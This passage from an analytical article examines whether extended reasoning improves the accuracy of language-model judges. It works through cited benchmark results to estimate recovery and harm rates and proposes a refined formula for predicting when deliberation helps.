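How a model learned to reason also seems to matter. At the higher limit, the five Qwen3 judges used their trained reasoning mode, and all five improved on WinoGrande. The other eight were ordinary models prompted to explain their verdicts, and four of them got worse. In mathematics, however, the three largest Qwen3 models each lost between 4 and 6 points on GSM-Plus, even with trained reasoning.

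Some apparent errors may be in the answer key rather than in the judges' verdicts. On HellaSwag, where the solver picks the best ending for a short passage, Phi-4 and the two largest Qwen3 models scored between 79.2% and 79.7% at both limits. Three other reasoning judges also scored in that range. It would be odd for such different models to fail at comparing letters on the same fifth of the items. The scoring program may instead have read the wrong letter from some of the students' solutions. Laddha and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the task requires common sense. They report that the program found an answer in nearly every HellaSwag solution, but this does not show that it found the right one. If the key is wrong, more deliberation will not raise the score, and the formula would record those items as errors with a recovery rate of zero.

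### Lower effort in newer judges

The judges in these three studies have at most 14 billion parameters. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges graded 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Each judge had the reference answer and used three prompts, at either default or low reasoning effort.

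The judges' average accuracy was 96.5% at the default reasoning setting and 96.4% at the low one. GPT-5.6 Terra had the largest difference, scoring about one percentage point higher at the default setting, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher at the low one. The judges reasoned at both settings, so the experiment shows the effect of extending reasoning but not of turning it on. When models answered questions of fact, turning reasoning on had a far larger effect than extending it.

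Effort changed some individual verdicts even though accuracy was almost equal at the two settings. The judges gave 18,000 verdicts at each setting, with 644 errors at low effort and 623 at the default. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that 2.0% of verdicts, or about 360, changed with the setting. Going from low to default effort must therefore have corrected about 190 wrong verdicts and made about 170 right ones wrong. This gives a recovery rate of about 30% of the errors and a harm rate of about 1% of the right verdicts. The two effects nearly cancel because the judges had far more right verdicts than wrong ones at low effort.

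Some or all of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs, since judges sometimes change their verdicts even on identical inputs. There is no comparable figure for judges run twice at the same setting to set against the 2.0%.

The pattern of changes also depended on the item. Vaugrante and Hagendorff sorted the answers by how often the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed:

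| Group of answers | Number | Errors at low effort | Errors at default effort | Approximate recovery rate | Approximate harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 agreed | 429 | 0 | 0 | None to recover | 0% |
| At least 90% agreed | 124 | 144 | 119 | 71% | 2% |
| Fewer agreed | 47 | 500 | 504 | 19% | 11% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published error counts and the share of verdicts that changed. They show a pattern much like the difference between slips and mistakes. When a judge's error went against a near-consensus, more effort usually corrected it. On the ambiguous answers, most errors remained and a fair number of right verdicts became wrong. But the grouping produces part of this pattern. If nearly every combination gets an item right, a judge that got it wrong once will probably get it right the next time, whatever its effort setting.

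The study's method for deciding which verdicts were right also hides some errors. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed, the majority verdict counted as correct, and a person settled only the remaining 47 answers. If every judge made the same mistake, the study would count it as 60 right verdicts. It would therefore miss errors caused by shared gaps in knowledge or shared bad rules.

The instructions had a larger effect than the effort setting. The longest prompt told judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject a response for a single critical error even if its final answer looked plausible. Compared with the shortest prompt, it cut wrong acceptances from about 330 to 249 but raised wrong rejections from about 76 to 226. Raising the effort left wrong acceptances at about 431 and cut wrong rejections only from about 213 to 192. The prompt evidently changed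 the standard the judges applied, while more thinking did not.

### How the predictions fare

The formula's prediction about reasoning-bound errors has the best support. When Qwen3-4B judged mathematics and coding without a reference answer, its reasoning mode removed 83% of its errors. In these subjects, a judge can often work out the right answer from the information it already has.

The results also suggest that a stated rule corrects rule-based mistakes better than more deliberation does. The safety rubric corrected far more verdicts than reasoning did, and the longest prompt in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment changed judges' standards in a way that extra effort did not. But a rubric helps only if its rule is right, and the stricter prompt slightly lowered average accuracy.

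The small gains on knowledge questions fit the prediction for knowledge-bound errors, but they are weak evidence for it because none of these experiments established which facts the judges had stored. A judge that already knew most of the answers could also show a small gain. The Qwen3 models in these comparisons are small, and a larger judge might gain more from reasoning because it has more stored facts to recall.

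Slips fit the formula less well. When a judge has the reference answer, much of its remaining work is routine comparison, so slips should make up a large share of its errors, and deliberation should correct many of them. But the strong judges mostly made more errors on GSM-Plus when they had more tokens. Deliberation may still have corrected their slips. Qwen3-4B initially got only 2.3% of the GSM-Plus verdicts wrong, so correcting all of these errors would not have made up for the correct verdicts that deliberation made wrong.

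The real failure is the assumption of a single, low harm rate. The harm rate was at least 6% for several judges in mathematics and at least 17% for LLaMA-3.1-8B on WinoGrande, while it was about 1% for the newer judges. People's errors have a similar feature in Reason's account, since someone who interrupts a smooth routine to check it can lose their place. A better formula would divide the right verdicts into groups too, and give each group its own harm rate:

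change in accuracy = Σ (eᵢ × rᵢ) − Σ (aⱼ × hⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the share of all verdicts that are both right and in group j, and hⱼ is the harm rate for that group. One group might be verdicts that a judge reached by simple matching, which needs little thought and where a long explanation can lead the judge to a wrong answer. Another might be verdicts that were right by luck, which a second attempt could easily reverse.

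None of these experiments isolates lapses. Most of the judges compared whole answers or matched one answer to a reference, so they had no long list of checks where they could miss one. To measure a recovery rate for lapses, researchers would have to vary deliberation on a task with many separate requirements and identify which ones the judge skipped.

### Why the subject is a poor guide

The results do not support using a question's subject alone to decide when a judge should reason. On mathematics questions, reasoning helped Qwen3-4B when it had no reference answer but hurt it when it had one. On WinoGrande, with the reference supplied in every case, longer deliberation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 23 points and lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's by 16.

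The subject labels are also inconsistent. Half of the 620 JudgeBench pairs that Zhang and colleagues used are labelled "knowledge". These are college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including physics, chemistry and law. Some depend on recalling a fact, and others require a calculation. But RewardBench 2 puts some college-level chemistry under "math". The same error on the same kind of chemistry problem could therefore count as a knowledge error on one benchmark and a mathematics error on the other.

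An average over a category that mixes kinds of error can hide large effects. Suppose that half of a judge's errors on "knowledge" questions are reasoning-bound and half are knowledge-bound. If deliberation corrected 60% of the first half and 5% of the second (both rates are invented), it would correct about a third of the errors overall. A developer who saw only that average could not tell that the extra tokens were worth using only on the first half.

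Whether reasoning appears to improve an AI evaluator can depend on what its scores are compared with. Laddha and colleagues tested Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 with further training in reasoning. They had both models score conversations and compared the scores with those of two much larger models. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.57 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.21 for Phi-4. But when they compared the two models' scores for summaries with human ratings, Phi-4 did slightly better, at 0.52 to 0.48. The tasks differ as well as the raters, so this does not show that reasoning moves a judge away from human opinion. Still, a gain measured against other models may not carry over to agreement with people.

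The router that Zhang and colleagues trained is a more promising approach because it uses the question and both answers to decide whether each item needs reasoning. But it learns only where reasoning tends to help, not why the quick judge went wrong. A developer could add that information by running a quick judge a few times, checking whether it can solve the problem itself, and noting whether it has a reference answer. This might be worthwhile for problems like the rolling ball, which would fall under "knowledge" in JudgeBench. Reasoning helped little in that category on average, but a grader that already knows about rotational energy only needs to think about the word "rolls".
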